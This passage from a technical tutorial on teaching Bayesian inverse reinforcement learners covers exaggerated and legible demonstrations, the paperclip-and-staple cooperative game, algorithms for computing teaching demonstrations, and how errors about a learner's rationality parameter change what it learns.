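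A noisy-rational learner with a high β can also make this mistake, although it can look safe when there are only two candidates. In that case, C is a better demonstration than B at every finite β. At β = 5, the learner gives the target a probability of 0.993 after B and more than 0.999999 after C. But if the learner also considers w = 3, C at β = 5 is about 75 times as probable under w = 3 as under w = 2, and the learner errs in the same direction as the hard-rational one.

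*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses a model of human learners that lies between these two. A demonstration imposes the same inequalities on the reward weights as it does for the hard-rational learner, but weights that violate an inequality lose probability instead of being ruled out, and they lose more the further they lie from the boundary. For such a learner, C would lower the probability of w = 2 and lower that of w = 0 more. Narayan's teaching method also offers a way around the problem, because it shows people suboptimal robot behaviour as behaviour to be corrected. A learner who knows that a route is a mistake has no reason to look for a reward that would make it optimal.

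Sometimes the more convincing route costs the demonstrator nothing. An appendix to *Showing versus Doing* proves this for a grid of six cells with two possible goals, X and Y, and a start two steps from each. Steps are free, and there are two routes to each goal. The inner route to X begins with a step that would also suit someone heading for Y, and the outer route does not. Ho and colleagues need two inequalities, which hold for a noisy-rational demonstrator and also for one who occasionally picks an action at random:

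- If the goal is X, the outer route to X is at least as probable as the inner one.
- If the goal is Y, a demonstrator who ends up at X by mistake is more likely to have taken the inner route.

Let a and b be the probabilities of the outer and inner routes to X when X is the goal, and let d and c be the probabilities of the same two routes when Y is the goal. Then a ≥ b and c > d, so ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), and therefore

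a/(a + d) > b/(b + c)

With equal priors, the left side is the learner's probability for X after seeing the outer route, and the right side is the same probability after seeing the inner route. If a and b are both 0.25, c is 0.05 and d is 0.01, the outer route gives 0.96 and the inner route 0.83. A teacher who favours convincing routes will therefore take the outer one more often, while someone just doing the task may have no preference. Both routes reach the goal in two steps, so the teacher is only choosing between equally good routes. The outer route would count as an exaggerated demonstration only if it were also worse for the task.

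### Exaggeration without a limit

If only one rival matters, there may be no best demonstration, because a more extreme one is always better. Zhu's earlier example with two bell curves shows this most simply if we remove the limit d on the size of the examples. The curves are centred on −¼ and ¼, both with variance ½, and the teacher wants the learner to choose the left-hand one. The log of the ratio of the left-hand density to the right-hand density at x is −x, so an example at −1 adds one nat of evidence and an example at −4.6 adds 4.6 nats, enough to take the learner from even odds to a probability of 0.99. Ordinary samples from the left-hand curve add a quarter of a nat on average, so the learner would need about eighteen of them to reach the same probability.

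The number −4.6 lies about six standard deviations from the centre of the left-hand curve, which it is meant to teach. The learner still favours that curve because the number is even less likely under the right-hand one. Zhu limits x because he considers such extreme values undesirable, and without the limit the loss keeps falling as x goes to minus infinity. An example at −4.6 would have pulled the estimate of the learner earlier in this section, which considered every possible mean, far to the left of the target. Both learners use bell curves with a known variance, but they respond differently because they consider different hypotheses.

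The same problem appears in robotics. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, wanted a robot reaching for one of two objects to move so that a person watching could tell early which object it was after. They call such motion legible. Predictable motion, by contrast, is what the person would expect if they already knew the goal, and it usually means going straight there. Their model of the observer is a small Bayesian reward learner that assumes a noisy-rational demonstrator, and each possible reward is to reach some goal G at low cost. After the robot has moved from its start S to a position Q, the observer's probability for G is proportional to

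P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

where V_G(q) is the lowest cost of getting from q to G. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal and cancels, as the step cost did on the muddy path. The observer compares only how much closer the robot has come to each goal. A trajectory's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

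Dragan and Srinivasa measure cost by the square of the robot's velocity, summed over time, which makes V_G proportional to the squared distance to G. The difference between two squared distances is linear in position, so the log-odds of the right goal over the wrong one grow steadily as the robot moves in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals, moving further in this direction always improves the score. The more iterations the optimiser runs, the further out to the side it sends the robot, without limit.

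Their remedy is to cap the total cost of the movement, and they tested several caps on people. In the main study they recruited 320 participants online, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each watched one of seven slowed-down videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped the video when confident which goal the dot was heading for. In one video the dot took the lowest-cost path, and in the others it swerved as far as caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 allowed. The score, which rewarded early correct answers, was highest at a cap of 40. The researchers had expected it to fall at higher caps, but it did not fall significantly. With the widest swerves, however, people either guessed at the start or waited until the end.

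They therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of the lowest-cost path and of the paths with cost caps of 40 and 320. Viewers were most confident with the cap of 40. The paper reports p = 0.45 for the comparison that supports this, but that is probably a misprint, because the accompanying test statistic (t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom) is significant by the usual standard. Viewers of the path capped at 320, which swerved the most, were also significantly more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither goal, a hypothesis the model did not include. Capping the cost keeps the robot within the range where the model's hypotheses still fairly describe what people consider.

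Later work has extended legibility from goals to rewards in general, though *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) still defines it as Bayesian inference about a goal. *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) applies legibility to sequences of decisions with uncertain results, and uses the resulting policies as demonstrations for an inverse reinforcement learner. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) replaces goal locations with regions of reward, so the method also works for an agent that never reaches an end point. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) does the same by lowering the value of actions that other policies would be likely to take. An agent that collects reward on cells of its own colour then tends to keep off cells of other colours. This is exaggeration in the muddy-path sense, since the agent prefers actions that other policies would rarely choose.

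### What stops it

In a small world, the available trajectories are the first limit on how much a teacher can exaggerate. In the muddy path example, route C already crosses no muddy cells, so a teacher cannot exaggerate beyond it.

Teaching effort also limits exaggeration, but it does not always lead the teacher back to the optimal route. Suppose the candidates are 0 and 2 with equal priors, the teacher may give at most one demonstration, and each step adds a fixed amount to the effort. C has the lowest impedance when that amount is below about 0.079, and above that the teacher does best to show nothing. B is never the best choice because C's three extra steps provide so much more evidence.

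A demonstrator may also care about the reward it gives up while demonstrating. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) models a demonstrator with two goals, like a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn how. Such a demonstrator plans for how its actions will affect both the world and the observer's beliefs. On the muddy path, suppose the walker maximizes its own reward plus κ times the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the target. C earns one unit less than B and raises the logarithm by 0.318, so the walker takes C only if κ is above about 3.1. If C took 20 steps, κ would have to be above about 49. Because a longer detour loses more reward but hardly changes the evidence, this kind of demonstrator always limits the length of its detour.

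The third limit is a rival penalty that is more extreme than the target. When w = 4 has the same prior as w = 0 and w = 2, showing C teaches the wrong penalty, as the table of criteria showed. Even a prior of about 6% on w = 4 is enough to make B the better choice if the learner gives 0 and 2 equal priors. Exaggeration therefore depends on the learner being nearly sure that the penalty for mud is no higher than the target.

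Dragan and Srinivasa found the same limit with three goals arranged in a row. For the middle goal, the most legible trajectory coincides with the predictable one, because any swerve would suggest one of the neighbouring goals. With two goals, the most legible trajectory departs further from the predictable one when the goals are closer together, because the straight path gives less evidence about which goal the robot is heading for, and when they are nearer to the start, because the robot could still turn to the other goal without losing much efficiency.

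### Deviating towards the middle

A good teaching deviation can also be more moderate than the optimal action, as in the paperclip and staple game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use in their proof. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human knows θ and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. It starts with a uniform prior over θ and does best by acting on its posterior mean. Making 50 of each is best if that mean is between 4/9 and 5/9.

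A human who maximizes immediate reward makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees the human make two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns 1, and the robot, now believing that θ is 0.5, makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. By showing indifference, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. Her total would still be higher with one of each if the robot produced only a hundredth as much.

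Making one paperclip and one staple leads to a total reward of 51, making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

The robot in this game is a hard-rational learner, and the human's demonstration falsely teaches it that θ is exactly 0.5. The error is harmless because 50 of each is also the right choice when θ is 0.49. A teacher who judged the lesson by the robot's belief in the exact value of θ would have no such reason to show indifference, so the result depends on judging the lesson by the robot's behaviour. The result still holds if the learner is not naive. A robot that comes to expect this behaviour takes one of each to mean that θ lies between the two thresholds, but its average estimate is still 0.5 and it still makes 50 of each, so neither side has a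 reason to change.

A noisy-rational robot with β = 1 would respond in the same way. Two staples would lower its estimate to 0.35, below 4/9, while one of each would leave it at 0.5. The human has to deviate unless β is below about a third, in which case two staples move the estimate so little that the robot makes 50 of each anyway.

Whether the teacher should exaggerate or moderate therefore depends on which wrong conclusion would be more harmful. The human in this game moderates to keep the robot from overreacting to a slight preference, while the muddy-path teacher with w = 2 and the single rival w = 0 exaggerates to keep it from missing a preference altogether. Moderation also helped with the maximum-entropy learner, where a target just above 3 made B a better single demonstration than the optimal route C.

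### Few demonstrations and many

Exaggeration helps most when there is time for only a few demonstrations and the learner assumes the demonstrator will make mistakes. It also requires most of the plausible wrong rewards to lie on one side of the target reward. How exaggeration changes as the lesson gets longer depends on its cause.

The total correction for the prior is fixed, so the correction per demonstration shrinks in proportion to 1/n over n demonstrations. The error from leaving it out shrinks too. On the muddy path with the prior centred on 0, a teacher who shows only B leaves the learner 1.11 short of the target after one walk and 0.21 short after ten.

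Exaggeration against a single rival does not fade in this way. With candidates 0 and 2, C remains the most convincing route however many walks the teacher shows, but its advantage in the learner's final belief shrinks to almost nothing. The learner gives the target a probability of 0.685 after one showing of B, 0.825 after two and 0.9996 after ten, so a teacher with time for ten walks has little to gain from detours. Detours still help a teacher who wants to show as few walks as possible, since C reaches 0.99 in two walks and B takes six.

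When there are rivals on both sides of the target, their spacing can cause a lasting deviation. With a target of 2 and rivals at 0 and 3, the best mixture included route A about one time in five, and adding more walks does not change that proportion. A finer list of candidates does change it, because the best mixture then depends on the closest rivals, which lie at nearly the same distance on either side of the target. When the learner considers every possible penalty, the best average approaches the one that teaches a maximum-entropy learner. With a target such as 2.5, the teacher therefore has to keep mixing in the detour however long the lesson lasts.

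## Computing the demonstrations for a Bayesian learner

With three routes and three mud penalties, a teacher can work out the learner's posterior by hand. In a larger world, the teacher has more trajectories to compare and needs the probability of each one under every reward the learner is considering. Computing these probabilities usually takes most of the time, because they depend on the options the demonstrator passed up. To find how likely a step towards a bridge is under some reward, the teacher needs Q\* for that step and every alternative, and those values depend on what the demonstrator could do afterwards. A higher mud penalty can change the best continuation from hundreds of states, so the teacher has to plan again for each candidate reward, unless its weights are a positive multiple of those of a reward the teacher has already planned for. In that case, the teacher can multiply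 the existing Q-values by the same number.

### Listing every reward and trajectory

If the learner has a short list of candidate rewards and the demonstrations are only a few steps long, the teacher should start by enumerating all the rewards and demonstrations. Ho and colleagues' Pedagogical Trajectory Algorithm does this. Its inputs are the start states, the candidate rewards, the transition function, the discount factor, β, the teacher's parameter α, a maximum length l_max, and a minimum probability p_min.

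1. For each candidate reward, solve the planning problem to get Q\*.
2. Turn the Q-values into a noisy-rational policy and store it.
3. List every trajectory from the start states that has at most l_max steps and a probability above p_min under at least one of the stored policies.
4. Fill in a table with a row for each reward and a column for each trajectory, multiplying the action probabilities along the trajectory.
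5. Divide each entry by its column total. With equal priors, this gives the learner's posterior after each trajectory.
6. Take the target's row, raise each entry to the power α and divide by the row total. The result is the probability that the teacher shows each trajectory.

With candidates 0, 2 and 4, a target of 2 and β = 1, step 5 gives the posteriors in the earlier table of criteria. At α = 1 the teacher shows B 54% of the time and each misleading route 23% of the time. At α = 5 it shows B 97% of the time. This randomness is useful for modelling human teachers, but a program that needs only the best demonstration can skip step 6 and pick the one with the largest entry in the target's row.

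The length cut-off, l_max, keeps the list of trajectories finite. With four actions at every step, there are 262,144 trajectories of nine steps and about 4.2 million of eleven. Ho and colleagues set l_max to 4 in an experiment on teaching which of three places was the goal. In a later experiment on colored tiles, the values that best fitted people's demonstrations were between 7 and 11. Some participants took more than 25 steps, so the researchers converted the model's distribution over trajectories into probabilities for single actions before comparing the model with people.

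Whether the teacher exaggerates can depend on the probability cut-off, p_min. Suppose the learner considers only w = 0 and w = 2, the target is 2, and route C takes 20 steps instead of 8. C is still the most convincing route, but its probability is about 0.0000017 under w = 2 and lower still under w = 0. The teacher shows C if p_min is 10⁻⁶, but a p_min of 10⁻⁵ excludes C, so the teacher shows B. Ho and colleagues fitted values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ for the tile experiment. The cut-off also limits the length of demonstrations, since a long trajectory's probability is the product of many probabilities. If four actions are equally likely at every step, no trajectory of ten or more steps has a probability above 10⁻⁶.

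If the best trajectory is exactly l_max steps long or only just clears p_min, the teacher should loosen these cut-offs to check whether the choice depends on them. Such trajectories are common with a learner that uses the action form, because when a loop adds evidence on every pass, the teacher does best by repeating it up to the limit. A penalty for each step gives the teacher a better reason to stop than an arbitrary limit.

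Lessons with several demonstrations are harder to enumerate. A thousand trajectories give about 167 million possible sets of three, including sets that repeat a trajectory. Adding one demonstration at a time, always the one that raises the target's probability most, avoids this enumeration but can fail. Suppose a flood closes route B, the candidates are 0, 2 and 4, and the target is 2. Showing either A or C alone leaves the target's probability at exactly one third. A teacher who stops when no single demonstration helps would teach nothing, although showing A and C together raises the probability to 0.88. Checking pairs before stopping solves this case.

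Enumeration requires a finite list of rewards, but the real learner may consider a continuum. Ho and colleagues tested whether this matters by computing teaching demonstrations for eight possible tile rewards and giving them to a standard maximum-likelihood learner, which could choose any weights as long as ordinary tiles were not worth more than zero. The learner came closer to the true weights with these demonstrations than with those the model produced by simply doing the task. This result comes from one small grid, but it suggests that the list can be coarser than the learner's own set of hypotheses.

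### Solving for the totals first

For a learner that uses the trajectory form, enumerating sets of routes repeats a lot of work, because many sets have the same size and summed feature counts and so teach the same thing. In Zhu's two-step method for learners of this kind, the teacher first chooses the best size and summed feature counts, then looks for examples that match them, a step he calls unpacking.

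Let n be the number of demonstrations and F their summed feature counts. For a reward learner, the first step is to minimise

−β w\* · F + n log Z(w\*) + log ∫ P(w) exp(β w · F − n log Z(w)) dw + effort(n, F)

The first three terms are the negative log posterior density of the target, apart from a constant that depends on the prior. Zhu assumes a conjugate prior, which here would act like a number of imaginary demonstrations with their own feature counts. This gives the integral a closed form in his examples, but usually not in a reward problem, since Z(w) is itself a sum over trajectories. The teacher can still use the method, because the exponent is linear in n and F for every w, which makes the logarithm of the integral convex in n and F whatever the prior. If the effort term is convex too, every local minimum is a global one. With a finite list of rewards, the integral becomes a sum.

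With candidates 0, 2 and 4, a target of 2 and an effort of 0.2 per demonstration, the minimum is at about 2.26 walks crossing 2.26 muddy cells in total. Zhu rounds n to the nearest whole number and notes that comparing several neighbouring values gives better results. Here two walks crossing two muddy cells in total are best, and the teacher can reach that total by showing B twice or by showing A and C once each.

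Unpacking is easy when the teacher can invent examples freely. If the learner uses only the sum, the teacher can give it n identical numbers. If the learner also uses the sum of the squares, three numbers with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5 could be 0, 1 and 2, but infinitely many other triples work. Zhu's general method starts from random samples and adjusts them until they match the required totals, although it can get stuck at a local minimum. A teacher of rewards cannot adjust a route by a small amount, because the route has to follow existing roads.

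In the first step, too, the teacher has to restrict F to totals that real routes can produce. With w = 0 as the only rival to w = 2, fewer muddy cells always means more evidence for the target, so an unconstrained solver would return a negative number of them. On a road network, the variables can be the number of times the whole lesson uses each road. Then n walks must leave the start, n must arrive home, and as many must enter every other junction as leave it. These constraints are linear, so the problem remains convex. A whole-number solution splits into n routes, though it may also contain a closed loop that no route touches, which the teacher has to remove or penalise. If the solution contains fractions, rounding may change the feature counts, so the teacher should recompute the learner's posterior for the rounded lesson.

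The compact form requires the trajectory-form learner in a deterministic world. It can handle demonstrations from several starts if the teacher counts how many begin at each one, because each start has its own Z(w). For a learner that uses the action form, the teacher needs to count how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The log-likelihood is linear in those counts, so the first step is still convex with a finite list of rewards, but there is one total for every state and action instead of one for every feature. When actions have random results, the teacher can't choose the outcomes and can only aim at expected totals.

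If the effort term is zero, the best number of demonstrations is usually infinite. In Zhu's example with three outcomes, the solver returned more than 3,000 examples because it stopped at its limit on function evaluations. If the number of demonstrations depends on the solver's settings, the teacher has probably left out an effort term or a target probability.

### Sampling rewards instead of listing them

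When the weights are continuous and there are more than two or three of them, a grid of candidate rewards becomes too large. The teacher then needs to estimate the learner's posterior by sampling. If the learner has already seen the demonstrations D, Bayes' rule gives

P(w\* | D, ξ) = P(w\* | D) × P(ξ | w\*) / m(ξ)

where m(ξ) is the average of P(ξ | w) over the learner's current posterior. A trajectory is a good next demonstration if it is much more probable under the target than it is on average. The numerator takes one planning solution. The denominator is the hard part, because it averages over every reward the learner still considers possible.

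Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, estimate this average by importance sampling. They draw hypotheses from a convenient distribution and weight each one to correct for the difference between that distribution and the right one. They choose the teaching examples with a Metropolis–Hastings search, which proposes a small change to the current examples and accepts or rejects it according to how the teaching probability changes. Because the search uses estimates in place of exact probabilities, it is a pseudo-marginal method, which samples from the right distribution if the ratio of the estimate to the exact probability has the same average for every set of examples.

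Dividing by an estimated m(ξ) breaks this condition, because the reciprocal of a noisy estimate is too large on average, and the excess grows with the noise. But at the 5% relative error that Eaves and Shafto aimed for, the excess is only about a quarter of a percent.

The researchers tested the method on topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics, rather than on rewards. For small documents they could compare it with the exact answer, a sum of 59,049 terms. When they drew hypotheses one word at a time, basing each draw on the words so far, 1,000 samples had an effective sample size of about 891, against 239 for uniform draws. With a sixty-word document and twenty topics, the method needed about a thousand samples to reach a 5% error, and that number grew linearly with the length of the document. Computer learners inferred three topics more accurately from chosen documents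 than from random ones, but the advantage had mostly disappeared by the fourth document. The researchers also used the method to pick the best single example from 1,000 film synopses. For a topic about war it picked *Apocalypse Now*, while the two synopses with the highest likelihood had nothing to do with war. A teacher choosing from a library of recorded demonstrations would face the same kind of problem.

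The simplest method for rewards is to draw a thousand weight vectors from the prior, solve the planning problem for each, and reuse the solutions for every trajectory. This works for short lessons, but fewer of the draws remain plausible as the lesson grows. Suppose the teacher draws 1,000 mud penalties evenly between 0 and 10, and the learner then sees a hundred sampled walks from a walker with a penalty of 2.5. The draws are now equivalent to only about 55 independent samples from the learner's posterior. With ten unknown weights, each determined as precisely as this one, probably none of the thousand draws would be close to the walker's weights. A falling effective sample size indicates this problem, and the teacher then needs draws from the learner's current posterior.

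Samplers for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning provide these draws. Ramachandran and Amir's original method, PolicyWalk, proposes a slightly different reward, solves the planning problem, and accepts or rejects the proposal, often thousands of times. The ValueWalk sampler of Bajgar and colleagues proposes Q-values instead and computes the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π_Q(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

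Here π_Q is the policy that picks the best action under Q, or a smooth approximation to it. Computing the rewards from Q takes one pass over the states instead of solving the full planning problem. Because the calculation is smooth, the sampler can also follow the gradient of the posterior and make larger jumps without most being rejected. A correction term accounts for the change from rewards to Q-values, but Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made little difference. The table shows how many seconds each method needed per effective sample on gridworlds. The middle row is PolicyWalk with the same gradient-based jumps.

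| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, so the speedup did not come from a worse approximation. On control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while the variational method AVRIL took one to five minutes. Variational methods, including the more recent *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. On the small grid, AVRIL's posterior was too narrow, and the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it. A teacher whose learner uses such a method should compute the learner's approximate posterior, because the exact one would misrepresent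 what the learner believes.

Even a fast sampler is too slow to run for every candidate demonstration. At 0.77 seconds per effective sample, drawing a thousand takes about 13 minutes, and repeating this for all 262,144 nine-step trajectories would take more than six years. The teacher should run the sampler once on the demonstrations chosen so far and use those samples to estimate m(ξ) for every candidate. With ValueWalk, each sample already includes its Q-values, so these estimates require no further planning. After adding a few demonstrations, the teacher runs the sampler again.

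### Planning over the learner's beliefs

Listing every trajectory is impractical when demonstrations are long. The teacher does not need the list if the learner uses the action form and the target w\* has only one rival, w. Each action then adds log [P(a | s, w\*) / P(a | s, w)] to the target's log-odds, and these gains add up along the trajectory. The teacher can therefore treat the gain as a reward and solve an ordinary planning problem, optionally with a penalty for each step. On a grid with 36 states, four actions and a limit of eleven steps, this takes about 1,600 evaluations, compared with 4.2 million trajectories in the full list.

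With several rivals, the best next action depends on which of them the learner still believes. The teacher therefore has to plan over pairs of a world state and a learner belief, and every action changes both. The number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of candidate rewards. With eight candidates and only 50 values for each of the seven log-odds, there are about 780 billion beliefs for every world state. In practice, a teacher has to look only a few steps ahead or plan only for beliefs the learner is likely to reach.

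Robotics researchers have studied the same problem with human observers. In an observer-aware Markov decision process, an observer expects an agent to pursue some task, and the agent considers what the observer will infer when it plans its actions. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends this to observers who see only part of what happens, so the agent may choose a path on which the observer can see it. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), some earlier models use the same decision process for the planner and the observer. A teacher who uses one process for both must be sure that the learner knows the same routes, because the learner's inference depends on the alternatives it thinks the demonstrator had.

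If the learner also acts during the lesson, its beliefs affect the world and the teacher's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this case as a cooperative game. In general, known algorithms for planning with two agents who have different information take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. In this game, however, the only private information is the reward parameter θ, which the human sees at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner cannot see the full state and acts on its beliefs about it.

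The single planner is an imaginary coordinator who does not know θ. At each step it chooses an action for the robot and a rule for what the human should do for each possible θ. It then sees what she does and updates its belief. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the world state and the robot's belief about θ.

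The number of rules is still a problem. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a human and a robot who prepare a meal together. At every step, each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the human has 4² = 16 rules, which make 64 combinations with the robot's four actions. With eight recipes, there would be 262,144 combinations.

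Malik and colleagues remove the rules by planning backwards from the end of the game. Any plan the robot might follow specifies how it would respond to each human action. Because the human knows θ and the state, the planner can calculate the value of each of her actions and keep only the best one for each θ. This leaves the robot's four actions to compare. The researchers prove that the solution is still optimal and report that exact solvers ran several orders of magnitude faster.

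Their method can also replace the human's best action with a noisy-rational choice. The Q-values in that choice include the robot's future response, so this robot expects the human to choose actions partly as signals. A standard, or literal, Bayesian learner does not, so a demonstration that solves the cooperative game may not be the best one for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the reduction assumes both players can follow a policy computed in advance, an assumption they call clearly infeasible in reality. When the learner is literal, its updating rule is fixed, and the teacher again plans alone over states and beliefs.

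### Letting β go to infinity

The teacher can skip most of this computation by assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator (β = ∞). It can then treat the learner as hard-rational and look for a small set of demonstrations that imposes every inequality the target reward implies. For demonstrations, this requires solving the planning problem only for the target reward, once in each environment.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this shortcut to several environments and four kinds of feedback. The teacher can give a demonstration, say which of two trajectories is better, correct a trajectory the robot has followed, or stop the robot partway. In the limit, each kind of feedback becomes one or more inequalities of the form w · (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the discounted feature counts of the preferred and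 rejected trajectories.

The algorithm collects every distinct inequality that the training environments can supply. It repeatedly picks the environment that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover them all. It then picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. This greedy method keeps the lesson small but does not guarantee the smallest one.

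A teacher may need several environments because a single one may never reveal a trade-off, however much feedback the teacher gives there. Larian and colleagues prove that if trajectories in a second environment can differ in a direction of feature space in which trajectories in the first cannot, some wrong reward satisfies every inequality from the first environment but violates one from the second. Some kinds of feedback also narrow down the reward faster than others. In a test on one small grid with between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards at every amount, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces.

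In the main experiments, the researchers generated 50 gridworlds and 50 worlds with lava and held out a fifth of each for testing. They compared the algorithm with a teacher that picked the same amount of feedback at random, averaging over ten runs. The learner taught by the algorithm had zero regret in the held-out gridworlds and close to zero in the held-out lava worlds, while the learner taught at random did worse with every kind of feedback. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm used 4.3 gridworlds and 5.5 lava worlds on average, while the random teacher used 5.2 and 7.1.

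The algorithm also covered every available inequality, but this is not very informative, because it runs until it has done so. Full coverage also doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In a map of all 50 lava worlds, the learner taught by emergency stops had a mean regret of 0.188, compared with zero for each of the other kinds of feedback. An emergency stop only compares a trajectory with a version of itself that halts early, so even a complete set of stops can leave important trade-offs undetermined.

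Larian and colleagues did not test the algorithm on a learner with finite β. They wrote down the noisy-rational likelihood for all four kinds of feedback but used only its limit as β goes to infinity. Their learner was a max-margin method, which finds weights that separate the preferred behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. They left noisy human feedback to future work.

The shortcut can fail on the muddy path. With a target of 2.5, one showing of B gives every available inequality, 1 ≤ w ≤ 3, so the algorithm would stop there. A Bayesian learner with β = 1 and a flat prior is still very uncertain after one walk, and repeating B makes it more confident that the penalty is 2. At β = 10 the shortcut is much safer, because B has a probability of 0.993 under w = 2.5 and 0.9999 under w = 2, so each showing hardly favours one over the other. The shortcut's safety depends on β times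 the gap in reward between the demonstrated option and the next best one. When this product is only one or two, the teacher could still use the shortcut to choose environments, and then compute the demonstrations with the learner's actual β.

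## When the teacher is wrong about the learner

The calculations so far assume that the teacher knows the learner's β, prior, features and way of interpreting demonstrations. A teacher who is wrong about one of these may plan a lesson that is too short or that teaches the wrong reward.

### A wrong rationality parameter

Suppose the muddy-path learner considers only w = 0 and w = 2, the target is 2, and the teacher believes β is 1 when it is really ½. The teacher expects one showing of route C to raise the target's probability to 0.94 and two to raise it to 0.996. The learner actually reaches 0.78 and then 0.93, and it needs four showings to pass 0.99. This error does little harm, because each showing still raises the target's probability and the teacher can show C again.

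Underestimating the learner's β can be worse. Suppose w = 3 has a prior of 2% and the rest is split evenly between 0 and 2. At β = 1, C is the best single demonstration, since it gives the target a probability of 0.87, against 0.67 for B. But if β is really 5, one showing of C raises the probability of the penalty w = 3 to 0.75, whereas B would have given the target 0.97. The learner then avoids mud more than it should, and further showings of C make this worse. The teacher has to switch to B, the optimal route, and needs seven showings of it to reach the 0.97 that one would have achieved at the start.

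If a maximum-entropy learner's β differs from the one the teacher assumed, the learner settles on the wrong weight however long the lesson lasts. With a target penalty of 2.5, a lesson of four Bs and a C taught 2.48 at β = 1. At β = ½ the same lesson teaches 2.74, and the learner then walks eight extra steps to avoid three muddy cells whose true penalties total only 7.5. The teacher has to change the mixture of demonstrations, and six Bs and a C bring this learner to 2.53.

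The learner may also assume a different kind of noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which a person follows the noisy-rational rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses uniformly at random. With three routes, even a very bad one then has a probability of at least one in thirty. After one showing of C, the learner gives w = 2 a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.94, and the teacher needs three showings instead of two.

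The learner's β may also not match how carefully the demonstrator acts. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating the demonstrator's β harms the learner more than underestimating it. In simulated gridworlds with very noisy demonstrators, a learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that had first fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback given under known rewards. The fitted learner did about as well as one that knew the true β. Fitting β also worked better in a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls.

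The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker than its experiments. It claims that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β, but the proof compares only the numerators of the choice probabilities. On the muddy path, for example, a walker with a penalty of 2.5 optimally takes B, but the maximum-likelihood estimate is 2 at every positive β. The paper also shows that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks towards zero as the assumed β grows. This matters only if another candidate reward makes the mistake more likely. If a learner sees C and considers only penalties of 0 and 2, it becomes more confident in 2 as β rises, although C is a mistake under that penalty.

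*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested four levels of β for the demonstrator against the same four for the learner, and also found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's β seemed better than overestimating it. If a teacher may make mistakes, it is therefore safer for the learner to expect them. This applies to the learner's assumption about the demonstrator, not to the teacher's estimate of the learner's β, where guessing low was the more dangerous mistake above.

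### Why an intermediate β is easiest to teach

The value of β matters even when the teacher knows it exactly. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues taught had the lowest regret at an intermediate β.

The muddy path shows why both extremes are bad. Compare the average number of muddy cells that the learner expects from a walker with a penalty of 2 and one with a penalty of 2.5:

| β | Expected if w = 2 | Expected if w = 2.5 | Difference |
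|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Near β = 0, the learner predicts almost random walks whatever the reward, so it learns almost nothing. When β is very large, it predicts that both walkers will take B practically every time, so it cannot tell them apart. In both cases many rewards lead to nearly the same feature counts, and a teacher with only a few walks cannot match the target's average precisely enough to distinguish them.

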